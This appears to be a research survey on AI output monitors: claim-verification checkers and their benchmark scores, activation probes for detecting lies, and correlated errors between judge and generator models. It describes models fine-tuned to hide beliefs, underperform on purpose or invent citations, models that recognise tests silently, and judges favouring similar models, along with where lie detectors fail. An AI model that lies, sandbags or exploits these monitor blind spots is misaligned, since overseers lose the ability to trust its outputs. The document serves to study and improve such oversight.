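A checker that approves every claim now scores 50%. The final score is the plain average over the eleven datasets, which gives some claims far more weight than others. RAGTruth has 1,269 unsupported claims, while AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has 57. Catching one more of those 57 raises the final score by 1/57 × 1/2 × 1/11, or about 0.08 percentage points, which is 22 times as much as catching one more in RAGTruth.

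### A small model that matched GPT-4

In 2024, people checking text against a source usually either asked a large language model or used a small classifier trained on natural language inference. The large models were better, but Tang and colleagues closed most of the gap by changing the classifiers' training data.

They started from a claim and had GPT-3.5 split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a second document that no longer supports the claim. In another procedure, they started from real documents, had GPT-4 summarize sections, and deleted sentences from those sections.

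The same claim appears with both labels, depending on the document, so a classifier that reads only the claim can learn little from this data. This removes much of the shortcut that Poliak and colleagues found in inference datasets.

The best model has 770 million parameters and was trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 ordinary inference examples. It scored 74.7 on the ten original datasets, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. A model of the same size and type, trained on 163,000 inference examples alone, scored 61.4. Both models shared the discriminative objective, so the gain came from the training data, which a generative model had produced.

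Contrastive training can also help a checker of this kind, provided it reads the claim and document together. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, first trained a small model to separate supported from unsupported claims about the same document, and to treat paraphrases alike. Only then did they train it as a classifier. Its average F1 on LLM-AggreFact was 79.1, compared with 76.8 for the same kind of classifier without the first stage. (F1 and balanced accuracy are different measures, so these figures don't belong beside the others in this section.)

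### The leaderboard in November 2026

The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for GauntletScore and the six best published checkers as of 15 November 2026. The last two columns give scores on two of the hardest datasets, one of news summaries and one of answers to experts' questions.

| Checker | Parameters | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.51 | 76.45 | 59.98 |
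| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not listed | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | not listed | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

The top five published checkers on this benchmark are all *decision models*, which answer a question with a probability instead of text. (Jev is the one trained for calibrated decisions.) So checkers with a discriminative output lead the benchmark, but they are no longer small. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4, which is 3.7 points better than the 2024 model, but it has about 35 times as many parameters.

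GauntletScore combines two commercial decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. It breaks a claim into parts and asks the models a closed question about each part. It starts with even odds that the claim is supported, then multiplies the odds by a limited factor for each answer. It counts a contradiction only if two models report it.

GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, which is less than a single unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN can shift the score. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53 and call the two systems indistinguishable. They are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, though they froze the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim. They withheld the cost of the run, but it must have been considerably higher than for a decision model alone, because about four claims in five needed the slower frontier model.

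GauntletScore's clearest gain is on AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences often has one wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while its two decision models caught 21 and 19 alone. Over half of its net advantage seems to come from reading one sentence at a time, so splitting claims into sentences may matter more for long claims than it appears from Tang and colleagues' averages.

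### Equal scores, different errors

Hobbs and Hinson also ran the frontier model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The table shows averages over the eleven datasets, in percent.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Frontier model | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
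| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

The balanced accuracies are within about two points of each other, but the decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model accepts only a fifth.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern with named models. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each checked 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8, a smaller difference than between two runs of Jev. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. But Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

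However, the prompt told Astra to answer with a single label rather than write out its check, and in 407 of the 495 calls it used no reasoning tokens. With the same prompt, a higher effort setting raised its score to 74.1 and its cost to $10.70. The experiment therefore compares two ways of giving a short verdict and doesn't show how much a written check would add.

Which mix of errors is better depends on how many claims are false. RAGTruth has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. Decision model A catches about 1,001 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 1,102 supported ones. GauntletScore catches about 1,152 and wrongly flags about 2,280. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.8 to 85.8, but it raises nearly eight extra false alarms for each extra unsupported claim it catches. A hospital might accept that trade-off when checking medication instructions,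 but an airline that blocks every flagged reply probably wouldn't.

Some of the difference may be a matter of thresholds. Jev returns a probability, so a developer can demand more than 0.5 before accepting a claim. OpenAI's interface gives no token probabilities for Astra, which rules out the same adjustment. (A developer can also send only Jev's doubtful cases to Astra.)

### Answers that get steadily worse

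A long answer can be partly wrong, so a useful score should fall as errors accumulate. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores do this, using 100 questions from Google searches. They had a language model paraphrase each correct answer and then corrupt it in four stages. In an answer about American independence, the date first changes from 4 July to 5 August, then the year becomes 1781, and by the last stage the colonies gain independence from Spain instead of Britain.

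They compared three kinds of scorer, all of which could see the correct answer:

- Six language models acted as judges and scored the whole answer at once.
- RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, had GPT-4o-mini split the answer into claims and check each one.
- A variant of RAGAS had an open language model split the answer and a small inference classifier check the claims.

The researchers measured the correlation between the stage of corruption and the score, where −1 is ideal. The judges reached −0.62 to −0.74, RAGAS −0.87, and the variant with the classifier −0.82 or −0.83, depending on the language model. This measure somewhat favours the pipelines, because a score that counts correct claims drops in fairly even steps when errors are added in fairly even steps. But the judges also did worse on Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores, with −0.70 to −0.86 compared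 with −0.94 to −0.96 for the pipelines.

The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and used six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-4, Prometheus 2 and Qwen2.5), so they provide little evidence about current judges. They also don't show that classifiers beat language models, because RAGAS uses a language model for every step. The most informative comparison involves Llama 3.3. The figures on the two measures were −0.74 and −0.86 when it acted as the judge, and −0.83 and −0.94 when it only split the answers and a classifier checked the claims. The improvement seems to come from checking claims separately, whatever kind of model checks them.

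Empty phrases can also mislead small classifiers, a weakness this test couldn't reveal. Gharsallah and colleagues cite evidence that phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores that specialized checkers, including the 2024 model, give to text, while prompted language models are more resistant. A generator trained to score well with such a checker could learn to pad its answers with these phrases.

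### A verdict that comes before the explanation

Writing out a check can improve a model's verdict only if the model does it before reaching the verdict. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) studied a verifier that reaches its verdict first. The verifier is a 2-billion-parameter language model that compares a coding assistant's report with the records of its work. If the report claims that all tests passed but the log shows two failures, the model should quote the false passage and name the type of error.

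The model outputs a list of passages containing errors, always starting with the same seven tokens. The eighth token either closes the list, meaning the model found no errors, or begins the first entry. This token therefore shows whether the model is flagging an error before it identifies which passage is wrong. Gong and Chen supplied the first seven tokens as input and had the model generate only the eighth.

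On 2,015 reports, this gave an F1 of 83.43, compared with 83.41 for the full lists. Processing time fell from 446 seconds to 68, a saving of 84.8%. About 90% of the alarms were right, and the model caught 78% of the faulty reports. (Continuing to the end of the first quoted passage, so that a developer knows where to look, saved about half the time.)

This verifier is hard to label as either generative or discriminative. It learned by writing error lists and still chooses from its whole vocabulary, but in use it is a binary classifier. Its output token is in effect a yes/no answer, with a punctuation mark standing for "yes". Asking the same model directly for "true" or "false" gave a lower F1 on the development data (92.0 compared with 94.4), with fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

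A conventional classifier trained on the same data had an F1 of 77.3 on the 2,015 reports. It caught more of the faulty reports (84%), but only about 72% of the reports it flagged were faulty. In a later comparison, it took about half as long as the one-token readout. It has only 307 million parameters, so its lower F1 may reflect its size more than its training objective.

To check whether the model was judging reports by their wording alone, Gong and Chen changed the record and left the report the same. The verdict changed as it should in all 48 pairs of cases. The records were simple and artificial, but a model that relied only on wording would have got half the cases wrong.

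### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on the human labels being right. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using QAGS-C and SummEval, two older sets of news summaries. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content, then had two people recheck summaries where the models and the original label didn't all agree.

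On QAGS-C, the recheck changed 22 of 235 labels. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini rose from 88.7% to about 91.0% and Gemini from 86.9% to about 90.7%. The SummEval gains are partly estimates because the adjudicators rechecked only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries.

The procedure favours the models. The two adjudicators, who both co-wrote the paper, saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a vote settled the label, and each model's answer counted as a vote. Nobody rechecked summaries where both models' answers matched the original label, so any errors the models shared with the annotators still count as correct. But the models' reasons didn't always persuade the adjudicators. On QAGS-C, they accepted GPT-5 Mini's answer in only one of the 12 cases where it was the only model to differ from the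 label.

If the new labels are right, a perfect checker would score only 90.6% on the original QAGS-C. A similar rate of label errors in LLM-AggreFact would far exceed the one-point spread among its top five published checkers, but this study didn't test those labels. Within LLM-AggreFact, ExpertQA most needs rechecking, because GPT-4 scored 59.2 on it in 2024 and the best of the leading checkers in late 2026 scores only 60.6. Wrong labels could be keeping scores low, but so could questions that are hard for every checker.

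### Supported but false

Even with better labels, these monitors would only measure whether a claim matches its source, and a claim that matches can still be false. Gong and Chen's verifier, for example, can detect that a report contradicts a log, but not that the log is wrong.

Adding more documents can make this worse. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, a claim counts as supported if one document supports it. If an airline has shortened its refund window from 30 days to 14 but left the old page online, a search may return both pages. The monitor would then correctly label both "Refunds are available for 30 days" and "Refunds are available for 14 days" as supported, though only the second is true.

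Catching the outdated claim requires a judgement about the sources, such as which page is newer or more authoritative. GauntletScore normally searches for further evidence and gives some sources more weight than others. Hobbs and Hinson had to switch this off for LLM-AggreFact, because the benchmark allows only the text it supplies as evidence.

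## Honest statements: classifiers that read the generator's internal activity

A customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a cancelled booking can be refunded, and the chatbot replies, "I do not know the answer." If it does know, the reply is a lie, but it contains no claim that a monitor could check against the facts or the company's rules. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, includes real lies of this kind, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question though other tests show that it knows. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found 190 replies by Llama 3.3 70B in this dataset that consist of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 are lies and 112 are honest.

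A probe tests for honesty using the generator's activations, the numbers the generator computes as it processes and writes text. It doesn't test for correctness, so it should classify an outdated refund rule as honest if the chatbot repeats it sincerely.

### Training a probe

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list h of several thousand numbers. To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements with known labels, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". They save h from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens, and fit a logistic regression:

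p(true|h) = σ(w·h + b)

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Either way, scoring a new reply takes hardly any computation, because the generator has already produced h.

Researchers who train these classifiers hope that a model that has learned the right answer still represents it internally while writing a wrong one. They also hope that this mismatch produces the same pattern of activity in a lie about refunds as in a false statement about Krasnodar.

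Other probes are trained on instructions instead of facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same statement as its reply in both cases. They train the probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the…" but not for the ending. It therefore can't learn whether the statement is true, and the aim is for it to learn the intention to deceive.

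Both kinds of probe need access to the generator's internals, which an airline that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied this access for four open language models. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies, but seeing more layers didn't always help detect kinds of lies missing from the training data.

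### "Not" again

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) was among the first papers to train classifiers on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such classifiers mislabeled negated versions of the statements they had been trained on.

One possible reason is that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn whether two things are associated, as "Krasnodar" and "Russia" are. This matches the truth label in affirmative statements, but adding "not" reverses the label without changing the association.

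Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, looked for a direction that survives negation. They found that truth affects activations in two ways, one that is the same for all statements and one that reverses when the statement contains a negation. In a toy version with two numbers, the averages might be:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

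A probe trained on the affirmative statements uses the difference between the averages, (2, 2), as its weights. It can't separate true negated statements from false ones, because a true one scores 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and a false one also scores 0. If the second weight were larger than the first, the probe would score the false negated statement higher than the true one. When the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the differences in the second number cancel, the weights become (2, 0), and the probe separates true from false statements of both kinds.

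The fix works for negation because someone had identified negation as the problem. Al Zami and colleagues list other features that researchers have found probes relying on, including how probable the text is, its style and whether its topic relates to deception.

### Which lies a probe learns

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-based probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what affects their performance. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choices of layer and facts each explained less than 3%.

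No single probe worked well on every dataset. On one set of questions from the MASK benchmark, in which a prompt pressures the model to contradict a fact it states correctly when not pressured, a probe using the standard honest/deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Using instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best all-round probe 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this required seeing the results first.

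Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain plenty of information that separates lies from honest answers within a given dataset, but much of it may be specific to that dataset.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The best-known result for instruction-based probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, repeated the experiment and found that the released code did not match the described method.

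The probe scores each token, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. For the probe to flag 1% of harmless answers, the threshold should be the score that 1% of those answers' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Pooling gives long answers more weight, and it evidently put the threshold too low. Correcting the calculation lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

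The probe ranked answers as well as before, since only the threshold had changed. But a veto depends on the threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly change how many lies their probe caught.

### Models trained to hide what they believe

Most tests of lie detectors use models prompted to lie. A model that learned to lie in training would be more worrying, and researchers imitate this by fine-tuning models to hide something. But a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say so automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a detector that finds no lie in them could be right.

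The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately get maths questions wrong, but only in English, or invent academic citations about AI safety. To train each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 tidy them, and then fine-tuned the model on the tidied responses without the system prompt. They removed responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief.

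To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, they gave the models new tasks in which it mattered only indirectly. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use "contente", not "content", when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the hidden gender in 78% of such cases and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. Even a model that fully holds the belief may score below 100%, because it can sometimes answer properly without using it.

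Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- An instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- A follow-up probe asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at its yes/no answer. Its training data include models that lie and confess as well as models that lie and then deny it.
- An unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
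- A written-out judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

They first tested the four detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie about trivia they knew. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The table compares median scores on these prompted lies with scores on the models trained to lie. Each of the three detectors in the table has a threshold set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

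| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times in four, but its threshold was nearly useless. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, which means it caught only 5% of the lies if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

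Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of these failures. Cooney and colleagues also gave the system prompt about the user's gender to Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning it. The instruction-pair probe and detection with unrelated questions were already close to chance, so both seem to fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning hurt it.

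The written-out judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had selected the training examples by looking for the hidden belief in that reasoning. A model that kept the belief out of its reasoning would be harder to judge, and the selection would have excluded it.

The judge also depends on written reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on prompted lies. The other detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on the same models. So probes can help when the text contains few signs of lying, though they showed this advantage on prompted lies, the kind they detect best.

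### Playing a flat-earther

Prompted lies have their own weakness as test data, since a detector may recognize them from the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this with 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

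In this dataset, a probe can tell true answers from false ones just by detecting whether the prompt contains a persona. So the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The flat-earther then sometimes says that the Earth is round, and the probe has to use the answer itself to tell whether it is true.

They then built three tests that set truth against something that often accompanies it.

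After many rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one.

In the *persona belief* case, the prompt casts the model as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The right answer, 42, contradicts her belief.

In the compliance case, the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

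They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table shows the AUROC for some of these on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
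| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, and all but one failed the compliance test. The exception, a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

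The toy example for negation shows how a score can fall so far below chance. Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks compliance, and in the training data true answers average (1, 2) and false ones (−1, −2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives weights of (2, 4). The true answer "(13)" is then at (1, −2) and scores −6, while the false but compliant "[11]" is at (−1, 2) and scores 6.

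### The new probe

Von Klinski and colleagues removed this pattern from the training data. They trained their probe on statements about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated forms. They also added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, under a system prompt to answer "No" to every question. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The obedient answer is false and has more than 99% of the probability, so neither compliance nor likelihood predicts the label here.

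The probe is an ordinary logistic regression that reads the generator's internal activity at the marker ending the reply. Two changes account for most of its improvement over the older method, which trains on plain statements. Reading the end marker instead of the last word of the statement raised the AUROC on separate persona prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the contrary instructions raised the AUROC to 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

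The persona results are better evidence than the perfect scores on the three tests, because the researchers designed the training data with those tests in mind but included no personas in it. On the two Gemma models, the probe averaged between 0.900 and 0.988, though it did worse on fictional worlds. With Gemma 3 playing a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, the probe scored only 0.693 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

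Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee success either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 on answers with the same persona prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

The researchers have so far tested the new probe only on prompted models, short answers and well-known facts. They also trained it on labels for factual truth and discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so "honest" and "correct" always coincide in their data. To find out whether the probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts, they would need questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken.

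The experiment is partly encouraging for premise 2, that training on true/false labels teaches what makes claims true. Better-chosen examples made most of the difference, while the probe stayed small and its objective discriminative. But to choose those examples, the researchers had to know which shortcuts to rule out.

### The same sentence, honest or not

The chatbot's "I do not know the answer" is a harder case, because the reply makes no claim about the world that the model could represent as false. Al Zami and colleagues first built directions from role-play by subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. When they added characters who pretend not to know things, the resulting direction ranked the lies better, but mostly because it responded to the words of a denial. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this part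 of Liars' Bench without access to activations. Among the replies with identical wording, the main role-play directions did no better on Llama than random directions could.

They then built a direction to represent whether the model knows the answer to a question. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Because the reply was always the same, the resulting direction can't depend on its wording.

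This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It may also have picked up differences between the questions, since a classifier that read only their text distinguished the two sets 95% of the time. Across the benchmark, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of any model's lies when thresholds were set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

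### Whose belief?

Calling a statement a lie presupposes that the model believes something else, and researchers disagree about what it means for a model to believe something. Von Klinski and colleagues use the *default belief*, the answer that the helpful assistant gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. They check consistency by sampling five answers. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says that the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood may mislead a user whatever the model was doing internally.

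Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement. They accept that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. The same flat-earth answer can therefore be a lie under one definition and not under the other. This disagreement could partly explain the "Did you lie?" probe's low score with personas, since a committed flat-earther would deny having lied.

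An airline may want to block any false statement about refunds, whichever character its chatbot is playing, but a company that sells interactive fiction would have to switch off a monitor that flags every lie a villain tells. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that developers match probes to the kind of deception they are worried about.

Some models may have no stable belief to detect. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, models that had learned a new version of a fact still accepted the old one. Under the MASK benchmark's definition, a model has a belief only if it answers related questions consistently, so these models would have no belief about that fact, and stating either version could not count as a lie.

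Even when a model has a belief, proving it is difficult. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases in which some method reveals the lie, and the most dangerous lies may be ones that no current method reveals. Cooney and colleagues conclude that today's detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They think a detector could plausibly be one of several tools that point an investigator towards suspicious behaviour.

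### Activations turned into text

A monitor that reads activations can be a generative model instead of a classifier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The method needs no labels for truth or honesty, so researchers don't have to prove what a model believes before they start training.

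A description can also reveal things that nobody trained a probe to detect. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, descriptions showed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so a description could help the second model reconstruct an activation and still mislead a person.

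Methods that look inside a model are becoming more urgent because written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This could make the kind of judge that did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests less effective. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

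## Pairing a monitor with a generator

Suppose an airline's chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them false, and a monitor blocks any reply with a low score. If the monitor misses 20% of the false replies and blocks 5% of the true ones, customers get 20 false replies and 855 true ones, so 2.3% of the replies they read are false. If it misses 60% of the false replies and still blocks 5% of the true ones, customers get 60 false replies and the error rate rises to 6.6%.

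In general, let e be the share of the generator's outputs that are false, m the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and f the share of true outputs that it blocks. The error rate after the veto is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Dividing the false outputs that get through by the true ones gives the odds of an error:

[e/(1 − e)] × [m/(1 − f)]

The veto therefore multiplies the odds of an error by m/(1 − f), so it lowers the error rate only if m is smaller than 1 − f. A monitor that misses every false reply and blocks 5% of the true ones raises the airline's error rate from 10% to 10.5%.

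Premise 4, that the monitor's mistakes differ from the generator's, is a claim about m, which depends on whose errors the monitor is checking. Suppose every false reply is either a slip, such as a miscopied date, or a common misconception, and the monitor misses 10% of the slips and 70% of the misconceptions. On a benchmark with five slips for every misconception, it misses 20% of the errors. A generator that learned from much the same text as the monitor might produce five misconceptions for every slip, and the monitor would then miss 60% of that generator's errors.

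A developer can find this out only by labelling replies that the monitor passed, because the missed errors are among them. In 300 passed replies, an error rate of 2.3% would produce about 7 false replies and a rate of 6.6% about 20, so even a small sample is usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

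(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, which makes chance agreement 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.71. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

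Nine language models then judged 39 models' free-text answers to questions in many fields, without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation comes from accuracy, because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, which was still significant for every judge.

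One comparison gives a rough idea of m. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, although the 7B model got only 41% right in the multiple-choice version of the test. If its free-text answers were no better, the judge must have passed at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones, or 51%. For Llama-3.1-70B, from another family, the figures were 67% and 51%, so on the same assumption the judge passed at least 16 of every 49 wrong answers, or 33%. Because these are lower bounds, the gap between the true rates could be larger or smaller.

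The experiment doesn't show that similarity causes the generous scores. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

A comparison of 130 models on two benchmarks found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Preliminary results suggested that switching from transformers to another architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make errors differ.

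### Judges that favour their own work

A judge and a generator are most similar when they are the same model. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model judges favour their own outputs, so leaderboards that use such judges often exclude the judge's own model from the ranking. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough, because the judge will still favour models similar to it.

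Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference can come from a familiar style or from shared factual errors, and shared errors are the bigger problem for a truthfulness monitor. If the generator wrongly states that refunds are available for 30 days, a second copy of it will probably accept the claim. Hiding who wrote the reply might stop the copy from favouring its own style, but it won't help the copy detect the error.

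### Two monitors, one blind spot

A developer might hope to fix this by adding a second monitor of a different kind. We can estimate how much that helps from Do Rosario and Atef's study of 495 claims, in which Jev and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy.

Jev and Astra disagreed on 15.2% of the claims. Jev alone was right on 41 claims, and Astra alone was right on 34. Both were wrong on 66, compared with about 22 expected if their errors were independent.

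The paper's counts also show what would happen if a claim had to pass both monitors. The table's last column applies the formula for surviving errors to a generator that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Claim must pass | Unsupported claims missed (m) | Supported claims blocked (f) | Errors after the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 23.2% | 18.2% | 3.1% |
| Astra | 14.1% | 26.6% | 2.1% |
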